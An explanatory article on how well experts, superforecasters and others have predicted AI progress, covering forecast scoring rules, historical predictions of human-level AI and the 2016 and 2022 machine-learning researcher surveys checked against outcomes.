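# How well amateurs and experts predict AI progress, and why new methods and new ideas are hard to predict

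## What is predicted, who predicts it and how forecasts are scored

AI forecasting means predicting what artificial intelligence will be able to do, with a date or a probability. People have published such forecasts since 1950, and enough of the dates have passed for researchers to check who was right and how far off the others were.

Checking forecasts of AI progress involves two questions. The first is whether people who work on AI predict it better than everyone else, and the second is when anyone can predict it at all. Both answers depend on what kind of thing people were trying to predict and who counts as "everyone else".

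### Three kinds of target

The easiest forecasts to check are those of benchmark scores by a certain date, because the answer is a number. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to test AI systems. A survey by the website AI Digest asked for the best score that any system would reach on FrontierMath by the end of 2025. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The starting value was 2 percent, the best score when the survey opened, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

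The outcome of a forecast can still be unclear. The same survey asked about RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems, but the score used to settle the question covered only five of them. That score came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and rival models that weren't tested might have done better. A high score also doesn't prove that AI can do a researcher's job, because RE-Bench problems are well defined and give quick feedback, unlike most real research.

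A named milestone is an event that either happens or doesn't, such as an AI system winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The exact rules for deciding whether it has happened can affect a forecast more than the technology does, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The institute, which runs large forecasting studies, had asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a prize for each. Dan Mayland, the forecaster in the interview, read the prize rules. The Clay institute recognises a solution only if it has appeared in a qualifying outlet, at least two years have passed since then, and mathematicians generally accept it.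 Mayland therefore put 2 percent on 2027 and 40 percent on 2030. His 2027 forecast was low almost entirely because of the two-year wait, since even a proof published in 2026 would miss the deadline.

A forecasting question "resolves" when its outcome is settled under the rules written for it, and some rules are much harder to apply than the Clay institute's. A 2016 survey of AI researchers asked when various tasks would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to. This is hard to judge because a laboratory may never attempt the task, or may do it without telling anyone. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, counted only achievements that laboratories had made public, and admitted that some verdicts were a little subjective.

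The arrival of human-level AI gets most of the attention and is by far the hardest forecast to score. Many people call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but not all of them mean the same thing by it. In the big surveys, AI researchers forecast "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) instead set the bar at a commercially available system that outperforms 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks they do, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Even with this definition, the question resolves only when more than half of the institute's own panel agrees that such a system exists.

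Forecast dates for human-level AI depend heavily on how it is defined. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND research organisation, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite a 2023 survey in which the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116, 69 years later, for "full automation of labor". Even when the definition stays the same, changing how the question is asked can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years. Sarma and colleagues also note that the field has no stock of resolved forecasts against which to check people's confidence. An old prediction of human-level AI by 1990 was wrong, but a prediction for 2047 can't be scored for a long time unless the machines come early, so much of the usable evidence concerns benchmarks and milestones.

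### Who counts as an amateur

A specialist, or expert, is someone who works or publishes in the field, though studies differ on who qualifies. The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of more than 330 experts includes economists and policy specialists as well as computer scientists and people from AI companies, so a member need not have trained a neural network.

A superforecaster is a generalist with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his collaborators gave the name to the most accurate two percent of forecasters in a tournament sponsored by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Good Judgment Inc now certifies a small number of others through its own open tournaments. Superforecasters' records are mostly on subjects such as elections and wars, so whether their skill carries over to AI needs to be tested.

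Enthusiasts follow AI closely and forecast it because they want to. The 421 people who answered the AI Digest survey are the nearest thing to a sample of them, since the organisers recruited mainly through the social network X and a monthly newsletter. The label is somewhat loose, because Epoch AI reports that 73 percent claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, though four in five of those had five years or less. They were also an unusual group, as half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

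Finally, the public means survey respondents whom nobody chose for knowledge of AI or for skill at forecasting.

A superforecaster who has spent a career on geopolitics and a random survey respondent are both amateurs in AI, but they can give very different answers. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave an even chance of this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. Averaging the two amateur forecasts, one earlier than the experts' and one later, would give a date in the early 2030s, close to the experts' own, and hide the disagreement between the two groups. Asking whether experts beat amateurs therefore requires at least two comparisons, one with superforecasters and one with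 the public.

### Turning a forecast into a score

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 percent chance that some AI system will pass a certain benchmark score by the end of the year, and one does. That forecast was better than one of 60 percent and worse than one of 95 percent, and a scoring rule measures by how much.

The most common rule comes from the weather. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau worried that forecasters would study the scoring system instead of the sky, and would report whatever earned the best marks. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score that gives them no reason to. In its modern form for yes-or-no questions, with p for the stated probability and y for the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), it is

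Brier score = (p − y)²

averaged over all the questions. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The 80 percent forecast earns (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't.

The main alternative is the logarithmic score:

Logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to what actually happened)

Lower is again better. The same forecast scores −ln(0.8) = 0.22 if the event happens. If it doesn't, the score is −ln(0.2) = 1.61, because the forecaster gave the actual outcome only a 20 percent chance. Some sites drop the minus sign so that higher is better, which doesn't change how forecasters rank.

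| Stated chance | Brier, if it happens | Brier, if it doesn't | Logarithmic, if it happens | Logarithmic, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.91 |

The top row shows why a forecaster who answers 50 percent to every question gets a Brier score of 0.25, a number that comes up constantly in this field. Each forecast is half a unit from the truth, and half squared is a quarter. Someone who knows nothing about the questions can therefore score 0.25 by always answering 50 percent. Levermore points out that picking probabilities at random scores worse, about 0.33, because some random guesses give a high probability to the wrong outcome.

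The bottom rows show that the two rules treat very confident wrong forecasts differently. Raising a wrong forecast from 99 to 99.9 percent barely changes the Brier score, which can't go above 1. The logarithmic penalty rises from 4.6 to 6.9, and it is infinite for a wrong forecast of 100 percent. The forecasting site Metaculus avoids infinite penalties by accepting only probabilities between 0.1 and 99.9 percent on yes-or-no questions, according to its *Scores FAQ*.

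Both rules are "proper", meaning forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. For the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster who believes the probability is q but states p has an expected score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the expected score is lowest when p equals q. Someone who believes an event is 80 percent likely expects to score 0.16 by saying so and about 0.20 by saying 99 percent.

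Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that different proper scoring rules will rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Suppose nine of ten predicted events happen. A bold forecaster gave each event a 99.9 percent chance, and a cautious one gave each 70 percent. Lower scores are better on both of the rules compared here. The bold forecaster wins on the Brier score, 0.10 to 0.13, but the cautious one wins on the logarithmic score, 0.44 to 0.69, because the logarithmic score heavily penalizes the bold forecaster's one miss. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, uses the Brier score, while Metaculus bases its scoring on the logarithmic score.

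### Calibration, and the rules a forecaster has to beat

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give an 80 percent chance happen about 80 percent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Brier checked this on 85 rain forecasts. It rained more often when the forecasters gave rain a higher probability, but their highest probabilities were much too high. When they put the chance of rain at 80 percent or more, it rained only half the time.

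Measuring a forecaster's calibration takes many resolved questions, and the outcomes of AI questions tend to be correlated. One strong new model can raise scores on five benchmarks in the same year, so forecasts of those scores provide less evidence than five independent tests would.

Calibration alone also doesn't make a forecast useful. Where it rains three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30 percent" every morning can be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet. Brier gave a similar example using ten real forecasts, three of which were followed by rain. His original formula added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so its scores run from 0 to 2 and are double today's. On the modern scale, the forecaster scored about 0.10, which shows skill because saying 30 percent every time would have scored a worse 0.21.

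The same goes for AI, where a score of 0.25 is often too easy to beat. If only one in ten of a study's milestones comes true, a forecaster who gives every milestone a 10 percent chance scores 0.09 without knowing anything about any particular one. More useful baselines are "no change", which predicts that next year's value will equal this year's, and trend extrapolation, which continues a measured past rate of change. Both are surprisingly hard to beat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on a 2022 tournament that covered AI along with climate, nuclear and biological risks. On the questions that had resolved, individual specialists and superforecasters failed to beat either baseline, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that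 change slowly.

AI benchmark scores change quickly, so the trend is usually a better baseline for judging forecasts than "no change", which is easy to beat. Extrapolating a trend still takes some judgment, because a straight line through past scores will eventually pass 100 percent, unlike an S-shaped curve. Epoch AI found that people who extrapolated on RE-Bench reached different forecasts, apparently because they were extrapolating different things.

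For events with no trend, forecasters can use an even cruder rule called Lindy's law. If they know only how long something has lasted, they expect it to last about as long again. In the rule's usual form, something that has lasted T years has a t/(T + t) chance of ending within the next t years. A method that has led a field for twelve years would have an even chance of losing its place within twelve more, and a one in four chance within four.

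### Eras of AI

An era, for present purposes, is a period in which one technical method supplies most of a field's progress. A rough list for AI goes like this:

- Hand-written rules, from the 1950s. Programmers spelled out the logic themselves. Statistical methods that learn from data displaced this approach gradually, without a clean break.
- Deep learning, from about 2012. Neural networks with many layers learned from examples, and image recognition was the early success.
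- Scaled-up language models, from about 2020. Developers trained much larger networks on much more text and got predictable gains.
- Reasoning models, from late 2024. Developers added large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem, a grader scores the attempt, and the score adjusts the model.

Writers disagree about when one era of AI ends and the next begins. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) groups AI systems by the computing power used to train them. It dates the start of deep learning to around 2010 and the start of a "large-scale" era, with systems such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo, to late 2015, although it expresses low confidence in the distinction between large-scale and regular models. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) has the large-scale era beginning in 2016. Ilya Sutskever, a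 co-founder of OpenAI, divides the history by what researchers spend their time on. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he calls 2012 to 2020 an "age of research" and 2020 to 2025 an "age of scaling", and says both date ranges are approximate. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* divides the history by inventions and lists 2010, 2017, 2022 and 2024.

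This disagreement affects how forecasts are scored. If a forecast fails in 2016, one person can count it as a failure within the deep learning era, while another can blame the start of a new era. Anyone who draws the boundary after seeing the result can explain away nearly any failed forecast.

With that caution, we can test two claims against the record. The first is that forecasts of AI are good while a single method drives progress, and poor when the method changes. The second is that progress is harder to predict in fields that advance by new ideas than in fields that advance by steady work and spending. The researchers Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala called these two kinds of progress "insight" and "grind".

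## Ninety-five published dates for human-level AI, 1950 to 2012

The oldest forecasts of human-level AI are remarks in books, papers and interviews, each phrased in its own way. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter collected them for the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They found 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012, and 95 of these gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used the 95 to ask whether experts predict AI better than other people do. Their conclusion that experts do no better rested on a misread spreadsheet column, but several of their other findings hold up.

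### Turning remarks into years

Armstrong went through the list and reduced each prediction to a single year, using these rules:

- For a range of dates, take the midpoint, rounded down.
- For a year with a stated 50 percent chance, take that year.
- For a survey of experts, take the median expert's answer.
- For a prediction of something a little below or above human level, take the date as it stands. The list had few of these, and about as many of one as of the other.

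Phrases such as "within thirty years" called for judgement, since they can describe either a range or a deadline. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned-up version of the same list, gives the example of one person who expects AI "in about 100 years" and another who expects it "within about 100 years". They probably mean much the same thing, but treating the second phrase as a range and taking its midpoint would put their predictions fifty years apart.

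Reducing a prediction to a year also discards any information about confidence. You can't calculate a Brier score for "2030" without a probability. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, ran into the same problem with old forecasts on other subjects. He found it difficult to learn from forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead, partly because so many were vague or had no stated confidence.

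AI Impacts, a group that studies when advanced AI might arrive, later cut the list from 95 predictions to 65. It removed duplicates, survey summaries, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and statements that weren't really about general AI, and it added a few that Wang and Potter had missed. The median date by Armstrong's measure was 2030 before and after these changes. The mean moved from 2040 to 2046, but a few extreme dates have a large effect on it.

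### Always about twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala found that predictors' dates often differed by fifty years, and seven of the dates were later than 2100.

The predictions showed more of a pattern in how many years ahead they placed human-level AI. Of the 62 that Armstrong and Sotala counted as expert, 21 (34 percent) placed it 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 (39 percent) that they counted as non-expert. A cynical explanation is that researchers choose about twenty years because it makes their work seem important but lets them retire before anyone checks the prediction.

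Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012, and these showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a sign that newer predictions might have the same biases as the old ones. The resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks, because the failed predictions were bound to lean towards short forecasts. A prediction could fail by 2012 only if its date came before then, so someone who said in 1990 that AI was fifty years away couldn't be among the failures.

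Another way to look for the bias is to check whether people's answers changed over the decades. If they kept saying "twenty years" in 1970, 1990 and 2010, they probably weren't learning much from events. AI Impacts found that people predicted similar waits before and after 2000, and that the correlation between the year of a prediction and the length of the predicted wait was only 0.13. However, all six predictions from before 1980 gave waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years. Most of the predictions on the list also date from a single twenty-year period, so a change over the decades would be hard to detect.

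Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes–Garreau law. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired* magazine, coined the name in 2007 for people's supposed tendency to predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 of those (22 percent) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the dates were scattered evenly over the thirty years on either side of death, about 18 percent would fall in that range, so the predictions don't cluster much. If the law were true, older people should also predict shorter waits, but AI Impacts found almost no correlation between age and predicted wait (−0.017).

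### The misread column

Katja Grace explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) what had gone wrong with the comparison of experts and non-experts. The public spreadsheet had no column that sorted people into those two groups. It had eight columns for how each person had arrived at a prediction, such as by a causal model or a philosophical argument, and one was "expert authority". Exactly 62 predictions had that label, the same as the number of "experts" in the 2012 paper, and the other 33 matched the number of "non-experts". Sotala thought the label must have been used to separate experts from non-experts, and he and Armstrong agreed that the finding was a mistake.

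"Expert authority" seems to have meant that a prediction relied on expert intuition without further argument, whether it came from an expert or from a non-expert who went by what experts thought. Experts who offered a model or an argument went in the other group, with most of the amateurs. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, the roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec, the statistician I. J. Good and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber all appeared in both groups, because each had made more than one prediction and gave reasons for only some of them. The journalist Brad Darrach counted as an expert, while Marcus Hutter, who works on the mathematical theory of general intelligence, didn't.

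The people who appeared twice made up only a little over 10 percent of the data, so they can't fully explain why the groups resemble each other. Grace thought the label overlapped a fair amount with real expertise, but too loosely for us to learn much about experts from the result. Armstrong and Sotala had unintentionally found that people who give reasons for their dates pick much the same dates as people who don't.

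Armstrong then redid the comparison with four groups that AI Impacts had drawn up based on people's apparent research areas. "AGI researchers" work specifically on general intelligence rather than narrower problems such as vision or speech.

| Group | Predicted AI 10 to 25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
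| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All groups together | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers and futurists mostly expected AI fairly soon, other AI researchers were split, and half of everyone else put it more than 75 years away. The tendency to predict AI in about twenty years also looks less universal than it did in 2012, although Armstrong still saw it in every group except the last.

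The groups in the table are small. The smallest group sizes that fit both columns of percentages would put 7 of 13 AGI researchers, 6 of 22 other AI researchers, 7 of 15 futurists and 1 of 8 others in the 10-to-25-year range. The total is 21 of 58, or 36 percent, which matches the bottom row. If two of those seven AGI researchers had picked a later date, their group's share would have dropped from 54 percent to 38. If AGI researchers and other AI researchers really thought alike, there would still be about a one in six chance of a gap at least this large between them, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples.

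The median dates show the same pattern. For predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts found medians of 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers, about 2030 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else. The medians for the last two groups come from six people each.

If the differences are real, AGI researchers may know something that others don't, or people who already believe that general AI is close may be more likely to work on it, as AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* suggests. People who predict early dates are probably also more likely to announce them. When AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, the surveys tended to give dates roughly a decade later.

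### When experience makes an expert

Armstrong and Sotala expected experts to do badly before they looked at any dates, and the spreadsheet error doesn't affect their reasons. They drew on research into which kinds of work produce real expertise. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that psychologists disagreed about experts because they had studied different tasks. Some had studied clinical psychologists and found flawed judgement, while others had studied physicists and found mastery. Shanteau listed livestock judges, astronomers and chess masters among the professions with real expertise, and stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts among the poor performers.

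In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein were surprised to find that they mostly agreed about when to trust intuition. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. They concluded that intuition is trustworthy when the situation contains reliable clues to what will happen and the person has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Nurses in neonatal intensive care can sometimes spot an infection before a blood test detects it, because infected infants show signs that the nurses have seen many times. A trader predicting a share price has no such signs to learn from, because the price already reflects any useful public information.

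Skill at one task may not carry over to another, even within the same job. Kahneman and Klein mention auditors who are good with accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters who predict rain better than hail. An AI researcher may likewise be excellent at judging which experiment will work next month but unable to predict what will exist in thirty years. Success at the short-term task can even make the researcher overconfident about the long-term one.

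Armstrong and Sotala reproduced Shanteau's list of task features that help experts judge well. Predicting when human-level AI will arrive has few of these features, while predicting next year's score on a benchmark has many more.

| Feature that helps experts | Dating human-level AI | Forecasting next year's benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Quick feedback | None, often for decades | Within about a year |
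| Repetition | It happens once | Developers keep releasing new models |
| Agreement on what is being judged | Definitions differ widely | The test is fixed, apart from disputes over scoring |
| Stable conditions | Methods and budgets change many times | The test stays the same, though methods may change |
| Objective analysis | Little to measure directly | Past scores give a trend |
| A problem that splits into parts | Possible, but many forecasters don't try | Possible |
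| Some errors are acceptable | Yes | Yes |

Armstrong and Sotala thought the last row was the only clear point in favour of people who try to date human-level AI. The most serious problem for these people is slow feedback. Someone who said in 1970 that AI would arrive by 1990 had to wait twenty years to find out they were wrong. People who forecast benchmark scores find out much sooner. *2025 in AI predictions*, an online round-up, marked one forecast for the end of 2025 as false because Gemini 3 Pro's high score was 37.2 percent. The forecaster could then try again for 2026. But this practice mostly teaches people how fast the current method improves, and it may not help much when another method takes over.

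A forecaster can use a formal model instead of the intuition Kahneman and Klein were writing about. They cite a review of 136 studies that compared simple formulas with human judges, mostly in medicine and psychology. The formulas did better in 63 studies and the judges in 8, with no real difference in the other 65. But building such a formula requires similar past cases, and there are none for human-level AI. Many of the predictions in the database are based instead on the assumption that AI would arrive once computers matched the brain's processing power. That would be true only if AI needed nothing more than faster hardware, which Armstrong and Sotala would call a matter of grind rather than new insight.

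None of this proves that AI experts predict badly. *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (AI Impacts, 2015) says that AI seems to be a subject that experts would predict poorly, but adds that AI Impacts hadn't investigated how poorly.

### Five famous predictions

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, repeated the mistaken comparison two years before Grace corrected it. They reported a standard deviation of 26 years for the "expert" predictions and 27 for the "non-expert" ones, excluding dates beyond 2100, and took this as further evidence that the groups were alike. Most of their paper examines five well-known predictions one at a time, so it doesn't depend on the spreadsheet.

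The earliest was the 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which gave artificial intelligence its name. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon wanted ten people to spend two months trying to get machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these problems. Few people were better qualified, and Armstrong and colleagues judged the plan careful and plausible for its time. It was still far too optimistic, because the organisers had plenty of feedback on what computers could do with mathematics but almost none on how hard language would be.

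Ten years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, wrote a scathing paper that compared the field to alchemy. He predicted that the optimism of the day would fade, and that computers would struggle with ambiguity and context in human language. Armstrong and colleagues found these predictions correct, often for the right reasons. But Dreyfus went too far in suggesting that digital computers were already near their limits.

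So an outsider beat the specialists, but this is one case, and people remember it partly because the outsider was right. Armstrong and colleagues believed that outsiders' predictions are usually wrong. They concluded more narrowly that nobody in 1965 could have used credentials to tell which side to trust.

Of the five, only Kurzweil made enough dated predictions for a proper count. Armstrong and colleagues split the forecasts for 2009 in his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, into 172 statements. Nine volunteers then made 531 assessments, counting a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. They rated 42 percent of the assessed statements true or weakly true and 46 percent false or weakly false, and couldn't classify the rest. A second set of volunteers was harsher, rating 57 percent false or weakly false, but that exercise had looser controls. Armstrong and colleagues thought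 42 percent was impressive for such specific claims made ten years ahead. In his own reviews, Kurzweil gave himself 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147, and a forecaster who counts so many misses as hits loses feedback that could improve later forecasts.

The other two predictions had no dates. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a program could manipulate symbols perfectly without understanding them. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. Armstrong and colleagues extracted testable claims from both. One was that AI built on hand-labelled symbols would fail, and they judged it correct.

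### Disagreement, inaccuracy and expertise

People often confuse three claims about specialists: that they disagree about when human-level AI will arrive, that their dates are inaccurate, and that they predict no better than anyone else. The 95 predictions give different evidence about each claim.

The published dates show that specialists disagree, though some of the disagreement is about what counts as human-level AI. In interviews cited by AI Impacts, the researcher Pei Wang took it to mean a machine that processes information by roughly the same principles as a human. Nils Nilsson, another AI researcher, preferred to ask when machines could do about 80 percent of human jobs.

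Where people do mean the same thing, disagreement implies inaccuracy, since if two forecasts are fifty years apart, at least one must be off by 25 years or more. Some forecasts have already failed. The list has only seven AI researchers from before 2000, and their median date was 1988. Poor individual forecasts can still produce a decent median if some are too early and others too late, but we can't yet judge the median of the original list, because half its dates were 2030 or later. Later medians have been unstable. When Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, the median date was thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey a year before.

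This database doesn't support the claim that specialists predict no better than others. Armstrong and Sotala compared the wrong groups, and the corrected figures show that the groups gave different dates, but not whose dates were better. The early AI researchers do look worse than the eight futurists from before 2000, whose median date was about 2031 and hasn't yet passed. But the AI researchers had mostly made their predictions earlier, and there were only seven of them. In a fair test, specialists and outsiders would answer the same questions at the same time, and someone would still be tracking the results when the predicted dates arrived.

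## The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, checked against events

In May and June 2016, Katja Grace and four collaborators surveyed machine-learning researchers, asking for probabilities as well as dates. They invited people who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, so "expert" here means someone with a recent paper at one of them. Of the 1,634 people they contacted, 352 (21 percent) responded. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that the respondents were somewhat less senior and less often cited than a sample of those who hadn't replied, but came from much the same mix of countries.

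Grace and colleagues knew that experts on politics had done worse than crude statistical extrapolation in a long-running study, but they still saw some reason for hope. Individual breakthroughs can't be predicted, but long-term progress has been surprisingly regular in fields such as computer hardware, genomics and solar energy. The average of many people's guesses also tends to be more accurate than one person's guess picked at random.

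### Dates for 32 milestones

We can now check the survey's forecasts for 32 narrow milestones. They include folding laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee, and writing a high-school history essay that would get high grades and pass a plagiarism detector. Another is for a two-legged robot to beat the fastest human runners over five kilometres of city streets. Each respondent saw four of the 32, chosen at random, so only 24 to 52 people considered each one.

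Grace's team also split the respondents in half. One half estimated how many years it would take for a task to have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the chance that the task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. A task counted as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year.

### About nine expected, ten met

Levermore (2023) scored the forecasts of the half of the researchers who gave dates. By February 2023, six and a half years had passed since the survey, but Levermore used the forecasts for five and a half years because a laboratory may need up to a year to carry out a feasible task. Adding up the researchers' probabilities gave an expected total of about 9 of the 32 milestones. Levermore judged that 10 had happened, and was 90 percent confident that the true number was between 7 and 15.

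To calculate a Brier score, Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability the researchers had given. A milestone with a 10 percent chance by year three and a 50 percent chance by year ten counted as 10 percent. The researchers' median forecasts scored 0.21.

The first version of Levermore's analysis gave a score of 0.19. Levermore then changed two verdicts, deciding that AI hadn't beaten the best players of the strategy game StarCraft 2 after all, but that it could explain its moves in computer games. The StarCraft change didn't affect the score, because the forecast counted as 50 percent, which gives a squared error of 0.25 either way. The forecast for explaining moves counted as 10 percent, so its squared error rose from 0.01 to 0.81. Averaged over 32 milestones, that increase accounts for the whole difference between the two scores.

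Is 0.21 good? Levermore compared it with some altered versions of the same forecasts:

| Version of the forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| As the researchers gave them | 0.21 |
| Every date 1.5 times further away | 0.26 |
| Every date 1.5 times closer | 0.29 |
| Forecasts shuffled at random between milestones | 0.31 |

Moving all the dates earlier or later together tests whether the researchers had the overall pace right. They did, since the score gets worse either way. Shuffling the forecasts among the milestones tests whether the researchers knew which milestones would come first. The shuffle keeps the pace roughly the same, but poker might get the laundry forecast and essays might get the poker forecast.

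The shuffle is weaker evidence that they did than it looks, because Levermore shuffled only once and that shuffle was unlucky. The average over all possible shuffles would be about 0.27.

A harder comparison is with a forecaster who knows only that about 9 of the 32 milestones should happen and so gives each one a 28 percent chance. That forecaster would score 0.22, almost as good as the researchers. The researchers deserve credit for estimating the total, but their views on individual milestones improved their score very little.

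We can't tell from Levermore's scoring whether specialists beat amateurs, because nobody had asked superforecasters or the public to predict dates for the same list of milestones. Levermore suggested asking them next time.

### Which milestones came early and which came late

The researchers gave eight of the milestones at least an even chance of happening by Levermore's cut-off, and four of those happened. Of the 24 they thought less likely than not, six happened. The milestones they rated more likely did happen more often, though the difference wasn't large.

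Levermore found that progress had been faster than the researchers expected in text and code, and slower in game playing and robotics. Five of the six milestones reached earlier than expected involved language, speech or code: transcribing speech, writing simple Python programs, answering open-ended questions, answering questions with no agreed answer, and explaining moves in games. The four likely milestones that weren't reached were beating the best StarCraft players, beating the best Angry Birds players, learning to play Atari games within twenty minutes, and folding laundry. The total of ten milestones reached, against an expected nine, doesn't show this pattern because the early milestones offset the late ones.

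The most accurate of these forecasts was for when AI would win the World Series of Poker, with an error score of 0.01. The researchers gave this a 10 percent chance of happening by 2017, 50 percent by 2019 and 90 percent by about the end of 2021. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat professional players, including a former World Series champion.

The Python milestone required a system to write clean code for a simple task such as sorting a list, given only a description of a sorted list and a few examples. The researchers gave this a 10 percent chance of happening by 2019 and a 50 percent chance by 2026. It happened in about 2021, and the forecast received a penalty of 0.81.

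They were most confident about Angry Birds, a game in which players knock down towers of blocks with a catapult. They gave AI a 50 percent chance of beating the best humans by 2020 and a 90 percent chance by 2022. AI still hadn't done so by early 2023. The penalty for this forecast was only 0.25, because the 90 percent date fell half a year after Levermore's cut-off and the forecast therefore counted as 50 percent. With a slightly later cut-off, the penalty would have been 0.81.

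The history essay shows another oddity of the scoring. The researchers' median date for AI writing one was 2023. Levermore judged in February 2023 that AI couldn't yet do it, although ChatGPT had been out for a few months and other people disagreed. Counting the essay as a success would have worsened the researchers' Brier score to about 0.24, even though AI would have met their median date, because rounding had turned a chance of nearly 40 percent into one of 10 percent.

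### The same questions in 2022

In his June 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander graded the same 32 milestones and at first reached a similar verdict, calling the forecasts "just right". He counted six milestones that came before the date to which the researchers had given a 50 percent chance, and six that came after it. Only Angry Birds fell outside the range between the 10 percent and 90 percent dates.

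Alexander then looked at the repeat survey that Grace's team ran in the summer of 2022. The team asked researchers from the same two conferences the same questions in the same words, and 738 took part. Only about 6 percent of them had answered in 2016. The table shows how the two groups did on some of the milestones, using Alexander's judgments of the outcomes.

| Milestone | 50% date in 2016 survey | 50% date in 2022 survey | When it happened |
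|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python code | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Explain moves in computer games | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by June 2023 |
| Fold laundry | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by June 2023 |

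By Alexander's count, nine milestones had arrived earlier than the 2022 group expected, and none had arrived late or on time. The group had given eight of the nine less than a 10 percent chance of arriving as early as they did. The real number of early milestones may be higher, because Alexander marked speech transcription and making video from a new angle as achieved when grading the 2016 group but as not achieved when grading the 2022 group.

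Some of the nine milestones had already been reached when the 2022 survey went out. Pluribus had won at poker three years before, but respondents put that milestone five years away. Grace's team had kept such items so that the two surveys would match. A respondent who saw an old achievement on the list might reasonably have assumed that the question was about something harder.

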